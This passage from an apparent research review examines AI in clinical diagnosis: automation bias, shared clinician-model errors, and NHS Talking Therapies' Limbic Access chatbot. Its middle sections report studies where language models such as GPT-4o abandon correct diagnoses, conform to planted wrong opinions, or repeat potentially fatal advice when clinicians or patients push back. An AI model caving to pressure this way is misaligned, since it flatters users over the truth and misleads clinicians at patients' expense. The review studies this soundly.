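Clinicians may still follow advice that they rate poorly. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for written cases, with and without recommendations from a machine-learning system. The clinicians found the wrong recommendations less useful, but still chose less accurately when they saw them. Overall, the recommendations did not significantly improve their agreement with a panel of experts. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study mostly with nurses, found a similar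 mismatch outside psychiatry. Participants trusted wrong recommendations less on average than correct ones, yet accepted half of the wrong ones.

The closest experiment to a diagnostic one, reported in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), tested a tool built on BioBERT, a language model that is older and much smaller than those used in chatbots. The tool underlines sentences that match DSM-5 criteria for autism and suggests a diagnosis based on how many criteria it finds. Twenty-one clinicians and trainees each read four children's records, two with the tool and two without, and decided whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation.

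Participants were right in 62.5% of decisions when the tool was right and 40% when it was wrong. When the tool was wrong, trainees were never right, while clinicians who had finished their training were right two-thirds of the time. But the tool gave wrong advice in only ten decisions, four of them by trainees, so a couple of different answers would have changed these percentages considerably. The wrong advice also concerned just two children, whose records may have been harder to judge. In one of those records, the researchers had accidentally left a sentence stating that the child had autism. The tool suggested that the child did not, and four of the six people who saw its suggestion got the case wrong, compared with three of the six who did not see it.

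The participants' confidence did not reflect their accuracy. On a scale from 0 to 2, their confidence averaged 1.40 when the tool was wrong and 1.31 when the tool was right.

Nobody appears to have published a trial in which psychologists or psychotherapists received deliberately wrong diagnoses from a language model. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* also relies on a medical trial for its evidence of automation bias. The psychiatry residents who moved towards GPT-4's answers saw only errors the model made on its own. Wrong advice could do more harm in psychiatry than in the rest of medicine, because the same patient account can fit several disorders. It could do less harm if psychiatrists are as skeptical of AI in practice as they were in the Canadian experiment.

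### Errors that review cannot catch

A clinician could in principle recognize the errors described so far. Reviewers are much less likely to catch an error they would have made too. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes that hospitals count such shared errors before adopting a model. The clinician and the model would judge the same cases separately, and the hospital would sort the cases by whether the clinician, the model, both or neither was wrong.

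In a worked example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 8%, only the model in 6%, and both in 1.5%. The clinician is therefore wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases (0.095 × 0.075), about half the rate in the example. Their errors overlap partly because some cases are hard for everyone, and the model may also have learned clinicians' habits from text they wrote.

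In *Comparing Generative Artificial Intelligence and Mental Health Professionals for Clinical Decision-Making*, Wislocki, Sami and colleagues (2025) looked for one such habit in people and models: trauma-related diagnostic overshadowing, in which a clinician who learns of a patient's trauma pays too much attention to it and too little to the symptoms. The researchers used answers from 232 mental health professionals, mainly psychologists and social workers, who had read one case of obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and one of substance use disorder. One of the two patients had also experienced a car accident or a sexual assault. The trauma came after the symptoms had begun, and neither case justified a diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

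In January 2025, the researchers gave the same cases to GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3 and a version of Claude Sonnet. All four models rated PTSD as more likely when the case mentioned trauma. For the OCD case, Claude's average PTSD rating on a seven-point scale was 1.0 without trauma, 3.9 with the accident and 5.7 with the assault, though it gave OCD the maximum rating of 7 every time. When asked for a single diagnosis, Llama chose PTSD in 37.5% of its answers to the OCD case, while the other three models always chose the right diagnosis. The models were generally less biased than the professionals.

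Whether a model would correct a clinician's overshadowing may therefore depend on what it displays. A psychologist leaning towards PTSD would have a reason to reconsider if the model showed only its first choice, OCD. If it showed a likelihood for each disorder, the psychologist would see a high rating for PTSD and might feel confirmed. Wislocki and colleagues did not show the models' answers to the professionals, so this is a guess.

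A model's diagnosis can also depend on who the patient is. For *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,152 short cases, varying the patient's gender, race, age, income, English proficiency and place of residence while keeping the clinical text identical. Half of the cases clearly described anorexia nervosa, and the other half had vaguer signs such as reduced appetite and social withdrawal. The researchers tested a basic and an advanced model from each of five families.

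On the clear cases, the models diagnosed anorexia almost every time, regardless of the patient's background. On the ambiguous cases, they diagnosed it in 23.6% of answers, and their diagnoses varied with the patient's background. The odds of a depression diagnosis were 6.1 times as high for Black patients as for White patients with the same symptoms, and 9.6 times as high for Latine patients. The diagnosis itself was less than 6.1 or 9.6 times as common, because odds compare the share of patients who received it with the share who did not. For example, if 40% of White patients had received it, their odds would be 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. Odds 6.1 times as high would be about 4.1, which means that 80% of Black patients would have received it, twice the share of White patients.

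Clinicians tend to miss anorexia in men and in ethnic minorities because they associate it with affluent White girls. A reviewer with that stereotype would probably accept a model's diagnosis of depression in a Black patient who had stopped eating. But the models sometimes went against the stereotype, diagnosing anorexia less often in women than in men and more often in Asian patients than in White ones. In those cases, a clinician with the stereotype would at least disagree with the model and might look again. Because the ambiguous cases have no single right answer, the study shows that a patient's background shifts the diagnosis, but not which diagnoses were wrong.

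The audit that Amoei and colleagues propose would be difficult in psychiatry. They suggest rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the rate expected by chance. At the error rates in their example, a clinician and model with unrelated errors would pass that test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Even the Chinese study of hospital records by Sun and colleagues had fewer than 10,000 patients. A psychiatric audit would also need a reference diagnosis from other clinicians, who might miss anorexia in the same patients.

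### Remedies that researchers have tested

The simplest remedy is to ask clinicians to make their own judgment before they see the model's. In the study that Columbia DBMI describes, both physicians and laypeople deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, an experiment with trainee teachers, found the same. But the trials in general medicine showed that clinicians who judge first also hold on to some of their own mistakes.

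People who judge a case first can also be misled by wrong advice. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, dermatology physicians recorded their own answers before they saw the system's. They kept the right answer in 31 of the 48 decisions (65%) where they had been right and the system was wrong.

The system's citations, which are meant to help readers check an answer, seem to have persuaded the physicians to switch to the wrong one. The physicians kept their own answer in only eight of 23 decisions when they judged that at least one cited source supported the wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they judged that none did. The researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so the physicians may partly have judged a source as supportive because they already found the answer convincing.

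Explanations of the AI's predictions have a similarly weak record. The MIT IMES article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that clinicians diagnosing skin disease did best when they saw only the AI's prediction, with no explanation. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an imaging experiment in which predictions from a systematically biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. When the predictions came with explanations, accuracy was 63.9%, which was not a significant improvement.

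Warnings about particular answers look more promising. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested them in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. As before, the advice contained planted errors in three of six cases, but this time both groups received it. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic-light color for each recommendation. That group's reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher (1.4 to 13.9).

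If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it was about 15 points on each. That would be roughly half the 28-point loss in the illustration from the first trial, though the two trials used different models and different physicians. Some of the gain could also have come from the sound cases, if a green light encouraged physicians to accept good advice. Because the same group saw both the benchmark figure and the ratings, the trial can't separate their effects.

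The ratings might be less reliable for errors that a model makes on its own. They averaged the judgments of three other language models, which could probably detect errors inserted by people easily. Zöller and colleagues found that models tend to share one another's mistakes, so the light could be green for a wrong answer. For a psychiatric case, a traffic light would also have to distinguish the model's uncertainty from a diagnosis that is itself unclear.

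Amoei and colleagues recommend sending disagreements between the clinician and the model to an independent second clinician, much as Berger and colleagues do. This doesn't require a warning that the model may be wrong, but it misses errors that the first clinician and the model share.

### Does using a model erode clinicians' skills?

Clinicians can recognize a wrong answer only if they can still work out the right one themselves. The best measurement of whether AI weakens this ability comes from colonoscopy. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a study of doctors who had become used to AI assistance and then worked without it. Their detection rate for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, was 22%, down from 28% before they used AI. This before-and-after comparison can't exclude other causes, such as a change in the patients,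 and finding a growth on a video is a very different skill from interviewing someone about their mood.

People might also learn a model's mistakes. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people who had done a classification task with a biased AI kept making the AI's errors when they later worked without it. They also applied its bias to ambiguous items. The task was artificial, and the effect could be weaker in experienced professionals and stronger in trainees, who are still learning what each disorder looks like.

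No comparable measurements exist for psychologists or psychiatrists, but there are plenty of warnings. In *The Illusion of Competence*, Gavazzi (2026) imagines a psychologist who at first asks a model for occasional suggestions but eventually consults it before thinking about the case at all. Her reports look as good as ever, and neither she nor her clients notice any change. Gavazzi, a practicing psychologist, advises colleagues to work out their own explanation of a case first and then ask the model what they have missed. The advice is plausible, but his example is hypothetical. To find out whether the advice protects clinicians' skills, researchers would have to assign some clinicians to consult the model before making their own diagnosis and others to consult it afterward, then test both groups on new patients without the model several months later.

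## How a clinician's opinion changes the model's answer

Clinicians who see a model's answer tend to move toward it, and clinicians' opinions also influence the model's answers. A psychiatrist who types "I think this is depression, do you agree?" has put a diagnosis in the prompt. If the model then repeats that diagnosis, its agreement is weak evidence that the diagnosis is right.

Suppose a clinician correctly diagnoses 70 of 100 patients. A model that has read only the case notes agrees with 56 of the 70 correct diagnoses and six of the 30 wrong ones. When the two agree, the clinician is right in 56 of 62 cases (90%), and the model's disagreement flags 24 of the 30 mistakes. Now suppose the model also reads the clinician's diagnosis and agrees with 67 of the correct diagnoses and 24 of the wrong ones. When the two agree, the clinician is right in 67 of 91 cases (74%), barely better than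 the clinician's 70% without the model, and the model's disagreement flags only six of the 30 mistakes.

### Asch's conformity test with GPT-4o

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched another line in length. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* explains that the answer was obvious, but the other people in the room worked for Asch and sometimes all gave the same wrong answer before the real participant answered. *The power of social influence* reports that, on average, 35% of participants went along with them.

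In September 2024, Shoval et al. adapted this test to GPT-4o (*A controlled trial examining large Language model conformity in psychiatric assessment*, 2025). GPT-4o had to pick the circle most like a target, identify a brain tumor on a scan, and judge from a child's drawing of a house whether the child had depression, ADHD or no disorder. Each task had three possible answers. In the pressure conditions, the researchers first typed in the answers of five supposed colleagues, one at a time. For the drawing, they called these colleagues "licensed psychiatrists". Under full pressure, all five gave the same wrong answer, and under partial pressure, one of the five gave the right one. The researchers ran each combination of task and condition ten times, for 90 trials in all.

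| Task | Correct with no pressure | Partial pressure | Full pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching circles | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Brain tumor | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Child's drawing | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Shoval et al. conclude that conformity increases with diagnostic uncertainty. However, the circle and tumor results under full pressure differ by only one trial, so the pattern depends heavily on the drawing. The question about the drawing also changed, from which option "may indicate the mental state of the child" without pressure to which option "describes the picture" with pressure. Some of the drop from ten to zero could come from the new wording. The researchers could have tested this by asking the second question without showing any colleagues' answers.

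The trials also followed a fixed script in which the right answer was always depression and the psychiatrists' wrong answer was always no disorder. Ten runs of this script show how consistently GPT-4o responds to it, but not how the model would respond to other patients. A drawing is a poor substitute for a psychiatric assessment, which relies mainly on an interview. Shoval et al. themselves question whether such an ambiguous test has a true answer apart from what experts agree on.

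Deferring to five psychiatrists can also be sensible. Suppose each psychiatrist independently gives the right answer 60% of the time and each of the two wrong answers 20% of the time. Five votes for "no disorder" are then 3⁵, or 243, times as likely if the child has no disorder as if the child is depressed. If four vote for "no disorder" and one for depression, the ratio is still 3³, or 27. Anyone who was only fairly sure about the drawing should switch to the majority's answer. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) distinguishes using other people's answers as evidence from conforming to win approval, and the experiment with GPT-4o can't show which of the two occurred.

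The experiment does show that a few lines about other people's opinions can change an answer that GPT-4o otherwise gave every time. In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found some conformity in every model they tested, whether or not the model's first answer was right.

### Adding clinicians' reasoning to difficult cases

A clinician using a model is more likely to give it a list of possible diagnoses than the votes of five colleagues. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested how such lists change models' answers, using 61 cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between January 2024 and January 2026. They used eight models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and ran some with several settings for how much the model reasons before answering,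 which made 21 versions in total.

Each version answered each case 20 times under three conditions. In one, it received only the case. In another, it also received an expert's list of possible diagnoses, which included the correct one, and the expert's next steps. In the third, the researchers deleted the correct diagnosis from the list and replaced the next steps with ones an inexperienced doctor might suggest. In all three, the researchers instructed the model to analyze the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

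The expert's input raised the rate at which the models listed the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, and all 21 versions improved significantly. The flawed input lowered the rate by an average of 5.4 points, and 14 versions did significantly worse. The expert's list contained the answer, so a model could improve by copying it. The flawed list only left the answer out, which is a milder error than arguing for a wrong diagnosis. These results therefore don't show that good input helps four times as much as bad input harms.

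The models also repeated dangerous advice. Clinicians rated how much harm each flawed next step could do. On average, the models repeated 32% of the potentially fatal steps in at least one of the 20 runs. Keeping only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs cut that share to 5%, while retaining 73% of the expert's helpful steps. A clinic could apply the same filter by running the model several times, but would have to pay for the extra runs.

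### The same test with real clinicians' answers

Lopez and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the answers from the trial by Everett and colleagues that clinicians had written before seeing any AI output. Of 92 answers, 25 contained neither the correct diagnosis nor the steps needed to reach it. For the cases behind those 25 answers, GPT-4o listed the correct diagnosis in 482 of 500 runs (96%) when it received only the case, but in 306 of 500 (61%) when it also received the clinician's answer.

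Nearly all of the loss came from one of the trial's six cases, in which nine of the 14 clinicians' answers were among the 25. GPT-4o alone listed the correct diagnosis for that case in 90% of runs, so it could have helped most of those nine clinicians. After receiving their answers, however, it listed the diagnosis in only 2% of runs. In another case, eight of 12 answers were among the 25, but GPT-4o listed the correct diagnosis every time with or without them. Six cases are too few to show what makes a case prone to this loss. GPT-4o was also the most easily steered of the 21 versions on the journal's cases, so newer models would probably lose less.

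The chats from the original trial are consistent with this. In a sample of 58, the model's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 3% of cases when the model answered first and 48% when it answered second.

### Arguing with the model

Clinicians can also challenge an answer the model has already given. Lopez and colleagues had the models choose a final diagnosis and then presented an argument against it. The argument favored the correct diagnosis if the model was wrong, and a plausible wrong one if the model was right. An ideal model would always switch when it was wrong and never when it was right.

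| Model | Switched from wrong to right | Switched from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |

GPT-4o switched its answer almost every time a clinician argued for a different one, so the clinician could learn almost nothing from the switch about who was right. GPT-5 with reasoning was about four times as likely to switch when the clinician was right as when the clinician was wrong, so a switch was better evidence that the clinician was right. But it also kept nearly three-quarters of its wrong answers when given a good argument against them.

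The effect of a clinician giving reasons for their opinion differed between models. GPT-5 without reasoning abandoned a correct diagnosis in 46% of runs when the clinician gave reasons and 17% when the clinician only asserted a view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 43% of runs when given reasons and 74% when not. Advice to clinicians on how to phrase a challenge would therefore have to be specific to the model.

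Newer models still change their answers under pressure, at least from patients. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026), a simulated patient insisted on a wrong diagnosis over three turns without adding any symptoms. When the wrong diagnosis was close to the right one, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of these conversations, often to one the patient had not suggested. Across the nine models tested, a patient who voiced mild doubt without naming a diagnosis changed the leading diagnosis more often than most of the patients who named one. Asking a model "are you sure?" is therefore a poor way to check its answer.

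### A patient with a past manic episode

A hypothetical 34-year-old woman has had low mood, poor sleep and little appetite for a month. According to her notes, at 25 she slept three hours a night for ten days without feeling tired, talked nonstop, spent her savings and ended up in the hospital. If that was a manic episode, the DSM diagnosis is bipolar I disorder, even if her current depression looks typical. This affects treatment because an antidepressant on its own can trigger mania in some people with bipolar disorder.

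A model that reads only the notes would probably list bipolar I disorder first and cite the episode at 25. A psychiatrist who had overlooked the episode and written "major depressive disorder" would then have a specific reason to reconsider and could ask the patient or her family what happened.

Suppose the psychiatrist instead pastes in the notes with "recurrent depression, planning to start sertraline". The model might still raise bipolar disorder, or it might list major depressive disorder first, followed by other depressive disorders and advice on the dose. The psychiatrist could easily read that list as independent confirmation. Lopez and colleagues call this effect content steering, and argue that it is harder to notice than open agreement because the clinician's own ideas look like the model's analysis. They don't report results for psychiatric cases separately, so we don't know how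 often a model would miss the mania this way.

### Recording the model's answer first

The simplest remedy is for the software to send the model only the case at first, and to save its answer before sending the clinician's opinion. Lopez and colleagues recommend this order for models that conform strongly. Telling the model to ignore the opinion is not enough, since the models in these experiments had such instructions and still changed their answers.

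The software can hide the model's answer until the clinician has recorded a diagnosis, so that neither answer influences the other. The hybrid confirmation tree that Berger and colleagues propose depends on this separation.

A model that has already answered correctly can still give in to a user's false claim. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 500 medical questions. The models endorsed a false claim in 2.5% of trials when it came with the question, but in 7.0% when the user raised it after the model had answered correctly. In those later challenges, the odds of giving in were 2.6 times as high when the user claimed to be a physician as when the user was a layperson. Giving the models the verified answer reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

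The benefit of having the model answer first therefore comes from keeping its answer on record. In the example, "bipolar I disorder" should stay on the screen even if the model drops it after the psychiatrist objects. If the objection contains no new fact about the patient, the model's change of answer is not a good reason to drop the diagnosis.

### What the model loses

A model that works from the notes alone lacks what the clinician learned by meeting the patient. The psychiatrist may have noticed long pauses, a guarded answer about voices, or a husband shaking his head. When GPT-5.1 had only a transcript, it often could not rate symptoms that depend on observation. The notes can also omit facts. If the woman in the example told the psychiatrist that her ten sleepless days began when she started high-dose steroids and ended when she stopped them, those days may not count toward bipolar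 I disorder. The model's independent answer would then be wrong, and the psychiatrist would have to spend time working out why.

Nobody has measured the size of this loss. The experts' lists added opinions about the case but no new observations of the patient, so the 20-point gain from expert input is not an estimate of it.

One compromise is to give the model the clinician's observations but not the conclusions. The psychiatrist would enter "speaks slowly, long pauses, looks at the floor" and leave out "seems depressed". This helps only partly, because clinicians' expectations affect what they ask and write down. A psychiatrist who settled on depression early might never have asked about mania, so the notes would not mention any manic episode. At best, the model could point out that the question was missing.

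A clinician can also share a conclusion but mark it as doubtful. Lopez and colleagues added a statement to the prompt that the clinician was not confident in the reasoning. Without the statement, flawed input reduced the share of runs in which GPT-5 listed the correct diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%. Adding it eliminated this drop and preserved the benefit of good input. The statement was less reliable against dangerous advice. With this prompt or one of two similar ones, GPT-5 repeated 37% to 52% of the potentially fatal steps at least once, compared with 41% without any of them.

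A clinic could also ask the model twice, first with the facts of the case and then with everything the psychiatrist knows and thinks, and keep both answers. If the second answer differs, the psychiatrist can check whether the change comes from a new fact, such as the steroids, or only from the psychiatrist's opinion.

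## A chatbot that collects information before the assessment: NHS Talking Therapies

In an intake workflow, the software questions the patient before the clinician does, so the clinician's opinion can't influence the software, but the software affects what the clinician knows when the assessment begins. NHS Talking Therapies in England has used such software on a large scale since at least 2021. Studies of it report shorter assessments and better-prepared clinicians, but they don't establish that patients receive more accurate diagnoses.

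### From the website to the assessment

NHS Talking Therapies treats depression, anxiety disorders and related conditions such as obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). Patients can be referred by a family doctor or refer themselves by phone or online. The service received 1.83 million referrals in 2023–24, according to NICE's *Supporting documents for consultation* (2025). NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, advises the English health service on which treatments and technologies to use. About 40% of local Talking Therapies services use Limbic Access, a chatbot from the London company Limbic.

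Suppose a 29-year-old man is sleeping badly and worrying all day. The chatbot on his local service's website checks his age and where his doctor practices, and directs him elsewhere if he isn't eligible. Otherwise, it collects his contact details and the other information the service needs for a referral. He can stop there, and the referral will still go through.

If he continues, he describes his problem in his own words and fills in several questionnaires. On the PHQ-9, he rates from 0 to 3 how often he has had each of nine symptoms of depression in the past two weeks, including thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The GAD-7 covers seven symptoms of anxiety in the same way. The Work and Social Adjustment Scale measures how much his problems interfere with daily life. The chatbot adds everything to his electronic record and alerts staff if his answers suggest he is at risk.

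A clinician then assesses him, often by phone and usually for 45 to 60 minutes. The clinician checks the referral information, asks screening questions, discusses his problems and what he wants from therapy, and draws up a treatment and safety plan. They also record a "problem descriptor", the service's term for a diagnostic label such as generalized anxiety disorder. NICE's *Digital front door technologies to gather service user information* (2025) notes that, according to the service's national manual, nobody should assign this label before a clinician has done a full assessment.

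### Which parts use machine learning

Limbic Access has had at least two versions, which NICE distinguishes by regulatory class. The main published studies tested the older, Class I version. *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* (Rollwage, Habicht and colleagues, 2023) calls it a conversational AI chatbot but does not describe a large language model or a feature that predicts diagnoses. The chatbot's clinical questions mainly covered depression, generalized anxiety and daily functioning.

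The Class IIa version, in use by early 2025, adds a machine-learning model that estimates the probability of each of eight diagnostic categories from the patient's answers. The chatbot then gives the patient specialized questionnaires for the two most likely categories, such as a social anxiety questionnaire. The clinician receives a report with the scores, risk level and predicted diagnoses, but still conducts the assessment, unlike in some sign-off workflows.

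A competing tool, Wysa Digital Referral Assistant, asks its clinical questions only after the service has accepted the referral. It searches the patient's free text for signs of self-harm or domestic violence, using language-processing techniques and rules that match risky phrases. NICE's descriptions of the two tools do not mention a large language model, though both companies may have changed their products since. The studies are therefore evidence about giving clinicians information before the assessment, and a language model doing the same job could have different effects.

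### Results for 64,862 patients

Rollwage and colleagues analyzed the records of 64,862 patients who entered nine services between November 2021 and August 2022. Everyturn Mental Health ran all nine services. Of these patients, 21,568 used the chatbot and 43,294 came by other routes, such as a phone call, a web form or a doctor's referral.

| | Limbic Access | Other routes |
|---|---|---|
| Length of assessment | 41.6 minutes | 54.4 minutes |
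| Wait for assessment | 15.2 days | 17.4 days |
| Wait for treatment | 75.6 days | 80.6 days |
| Dropped out | 21.9% | 26.7% |
| Changed treatment level | 5.8% | 10.5% |
| Recovered | 58.0% | 27.4% |

All of these differences were statistically significant, including the 12.7-minute difference in assessment length. To count as recovered, patients had to improve by a set number of points and finish below the clinical cut-off. The recovery figures cover only the roughly 20,300 patients who had completed treatment.

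Patients or their doctors chose the route, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Someone who seeks help through a website may be more motivated than someone who goes along with a doctor's suggestion. The chatbot users also had slightly milder problems, judging by the treatment level they were assigned. Rollwage and colleagues adjusted for severity but not for age, sex or ethnicity, because they had no data on these for the other patients.

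The gap in recovery rates is a good reason to suspect that the groups differed, because a few questionnaires before the first appointment are unlikely to double the share of patients who recover months later. If differences between the patients explain much of this gap, they could also explain part of the other gaps.

Rollwage and colleagues treat the smaller number of changes in treatment level as a sign of more accurate assessment, but it is an indirect sign at best. A clinician may move a patient to more intensive therapy because the first treatment didn't work, even though the diagnosis was right, and a patient with the wrong diagnosis can stay at the same level throughout.

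Seven of the paper's eight authors held shares in Limbic. Six of them were employees and the seventh was a paid consultant. The eighth worked for Everyturn. These ties make independent replication more important, though they don't mean the results are wrong.

### The 3% who skipped the clinical questions

To test whether the advance information caused the improvements, Rollwage and colleagues also compared chatbot users with one another. About 97% completed all the clinical questions, while 686 people, or 3%, did not. Adding the patients who came by other routes gives three groups:

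| | Other routes | Chatbot, incomplete clinical information | Chatbot, full clinical information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of assessment | 54.4 minutes | 52.8 minutes | 40.6 minutes |
| Wait for assessment | 17.4 days | 20.2 days | 15.0 days |
| Recovered | 27.4% | 46.9% | 58.7% |

Most of the recovery gap of about 31 percentage points cannot be due to the advance information, because chatbot users who did not complete the clinical questions still recovered about 20 points more often than patients who came by other routes. Something else about the chatbot, or about the people who use it, must explain that difference.

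The remaining difference between the two groups of chatbot users is also uncertain. They were similar in severity, age, gender, ethnicity, disability and previous treatment, but one group chose not to answer all the questions. In a separate test with 32 former patients, 12 found the list of questions long and potentially overwhelming, and eight found the questions emotionally difficult. A person who is too busy or distressed to finish a questionnaire may also find it harder to benefit from therapy. Only 153 patients with incomplete information had finished treatment, so 18 more recoveries among them would have closed the gap.

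A simpler explanation for the shorter wait is that patients could book their own assessment through the chatbot, but only after answering all the clinical questions. Patients who stopped early waited longer than those who had never used the chatbot.

Changes in treatment level, the outcome closest to diagnostic accuracy, did not differ significantly between the two groups of chatbot users (p = 0.86). One group had so few patients that the study could easily have missed an effect, but it offers no evidence that the information made assessments more accurate.

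Rollwage and colleagues argue that self-selection is unlikely to explain their results, because another of their studies found that recovery rates rose across services that adopted the chatbot, compared with matched services that did not. Comparing whole services avoids bias from which patients choose to use the chatbot. But it doesn't show that the benefit is anywhere near 31 points, and services that adopt new software may be making other improvements at the same time.

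### How much time clinicians save

The length of the assessment depends much more clearly on the information. Assessments took almost as long for chatbot users with incomplete information as for patients who came by other routes, but about 12 minutes less for chatbot users who had answered everything. However, Everyturn also used the answers to book shorter appointments for milder or simpler cases. Some of the 12.7 minutes may therefore reflect how the service scheduled appointments rather than how quickly a prepared clinician works.

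Clinicians also need time to read the information. NICE cites company data from 38 clinicians, who spent an average of 1 minute 53 seconds reading it, though it is unclear whether they did so before or during the assessment. One expert told NICE's reviewers that reviewing a referral took five minutes with Limbic Access and three without it. Two others estimated that reviewing a referral without such a tool could take ten minutes or more. The reviewers therefore concluded that the net time saving is unknown.

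Patients may also have to repeat the PHQ-9 and GAD-7, because clinicians are supposed to collect them again if the assessment takes place more than two weeks after the patient filled them in. The average wait among chatbot users was 15 days, so this would have applied to many of them.

Limbic attributes about 8.5 of the 12.7 minutes to collecting data in advance, and the other 4.2 to better preparation thanks to the specialized questionnaires and predicted diagnoses. The explanation for the 4.2 minutes can't be right, because the 12.7-minute figure comes from the older version, which did not have the machine-learning features.

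Even a small saving would cover the price of the software on paper. An assessment costs the health service about £186, and Limbic Access costs at most £6.59 per referral. If an assessment lasts 60 minutes, the saving needed to break even is

60 × 6.59 / 186 ≈ 2.1 minutes

But a service recovers that money only if it uses the saved time for something else. In NICE's *Committee discussion*, clinical experts said that clinicians would spend any time saved on better conversations with patients, and that face-to-face time would not fall. However, Everyturn and a service using Wysa's tool both used the information to book shorter appointments for some patients. The service using Wysa's tool booked 30 minutes instead of the usual 60 for 91% of the patients who had answered all the clinical questions. Some of those patients may have needed a longer or second assessment later.

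### Whether clinicians diagnose better

Clinicians say that the information helps them. Mircea, McFadyen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-driven Mental Health Decision Support Enhances Clinician Resilience and Preparedness*, surveyed 131 clinicians in nine services about assessments with and without information from Limbic Access. Clinicians rated their own well-being 15% higher, their preparedness 10% higher and their mental effort 6.7% lower when they had the information. The benefits were larger for clinicians with heavier workloads and did not depend on experience.

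These moderate improvements in how the work feels could matter in a service that struggles to keep its staff. But the clinicians knew which assessments had involved the chatbot, and several of the researchers had ties to Limbic. The survey also measured how prepared clinicians felt, not whether their diagnoses were right, and a clinician can feel well prepared by a report that points to the wrong disorder.

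Limbic tested accuracy more directly in 2022, in an experiment that NICE describes. Forty clinicians read 40 example referrals and chose each patient's main problem, with and without the results of a specialized questionnaire that the machine-learning model had selected. The model had selected the right questionnaire for the patient's actual diagnosis in half of the cases and the wrong one in the rest.

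The right questionnaire raised the clinicians' accuracy by 9.1 percentage points (p = 0.0004). The wrong one lowered it by 2.2 points, which was not significant (p = 0.23). The published standard deviation implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −5.9 to 1.5 points for that change, so the wrong questionnaire could have lowered accuracy by nearly six points. This evidence is too weak to support Limbic's conclusion that its selection does not bias clinicians even when it is wrong.

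The harm may still be smaller than that of an explicit wrong diagnosis, which can lead to automation bias. A patient without social anxiety will probably score low on a social anxiety questionnaire, and the clinician can see from the low score that the model's guess was wrong.

According to Limbic, the correct diagnosis is among the model's top two categories about 93% of the time. If the experiment's results carried over to practice, the average gain would be

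0.93 × 9.1 − 0.07 × 2.2 ≈ 8.3 points

That would be a worthwhile improvement, but the 93% figure is hard to interpret. Depression and generalized anxiety are common in these services, so a program that always named the two most common categories would often be right too. The figure also measures agreement with the diagnoses clinicians recorded. In the company's most recent data, the model was already in use, so its choice of questionnaires could have influenced those diagnoses.

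A registered randomized trial sponsored by Limbic, NCT05495126, could provide better evidence. It compares the version with machine learning against the older one. In interim data from 5,030 patients, the newer version led to a significantly higher detection rate for specific anxiety disorders (p < 0.01). Limbic expected to finish the trial in December 2024, but NICE's documents contain only the interim result.

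The additional diagnoses could be disorders that clinicians would otherwise have missed. Alternatively, a high score on a panic disorder questionnaire could lead a clinician to diagnose panic disorder in a patient whose main problem is something else. An independent interview with each patient would help tell these possibilities apart. The trial also gives both groups a chatbot, so it can't show whether a chatbot is better than a phone call or an ordinary form.

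### NICE's conditional approval

In July 2025, NICE decided that services could use Limbic Access and Wysa's tool for three years while the companies gather more evidence. The companies must confirm every year that this work is on track, and NICE can withdraw its approval if it is not. The decision followed an early value assessment, which NICE uses for promising technologies that do not yet have enough evidence for routine use. The assessment did not cover predicting diagnoses, because the manual reserves diagnosis for clinicians.

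The reviewers found 13 sources of evidence, ten on Limbic Access and three on Wysa's tool. Only two were peer-reviewed studies, both of the older version of Limbic Access. The data on Wysa's tool came from the company and included no published research. The evidence gaps NICE lists include the quality of the information the chatbots collect, its effect on clinical decisions and the net time saved.

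One argument for the chatbot was that it could improve access to care. The other peer-reviewed study, by Habicht and colleagues (2024), covered 28 services. Referrals rose by 15% in services that introduced Limbic Access and by 6% in those that did not. Among Black patients, the increases were 40% and 4%. If the additional patients would otherwise have gone without treatment, the chatbot could be valuable even if it doesn't improve diagnostic accuracy.

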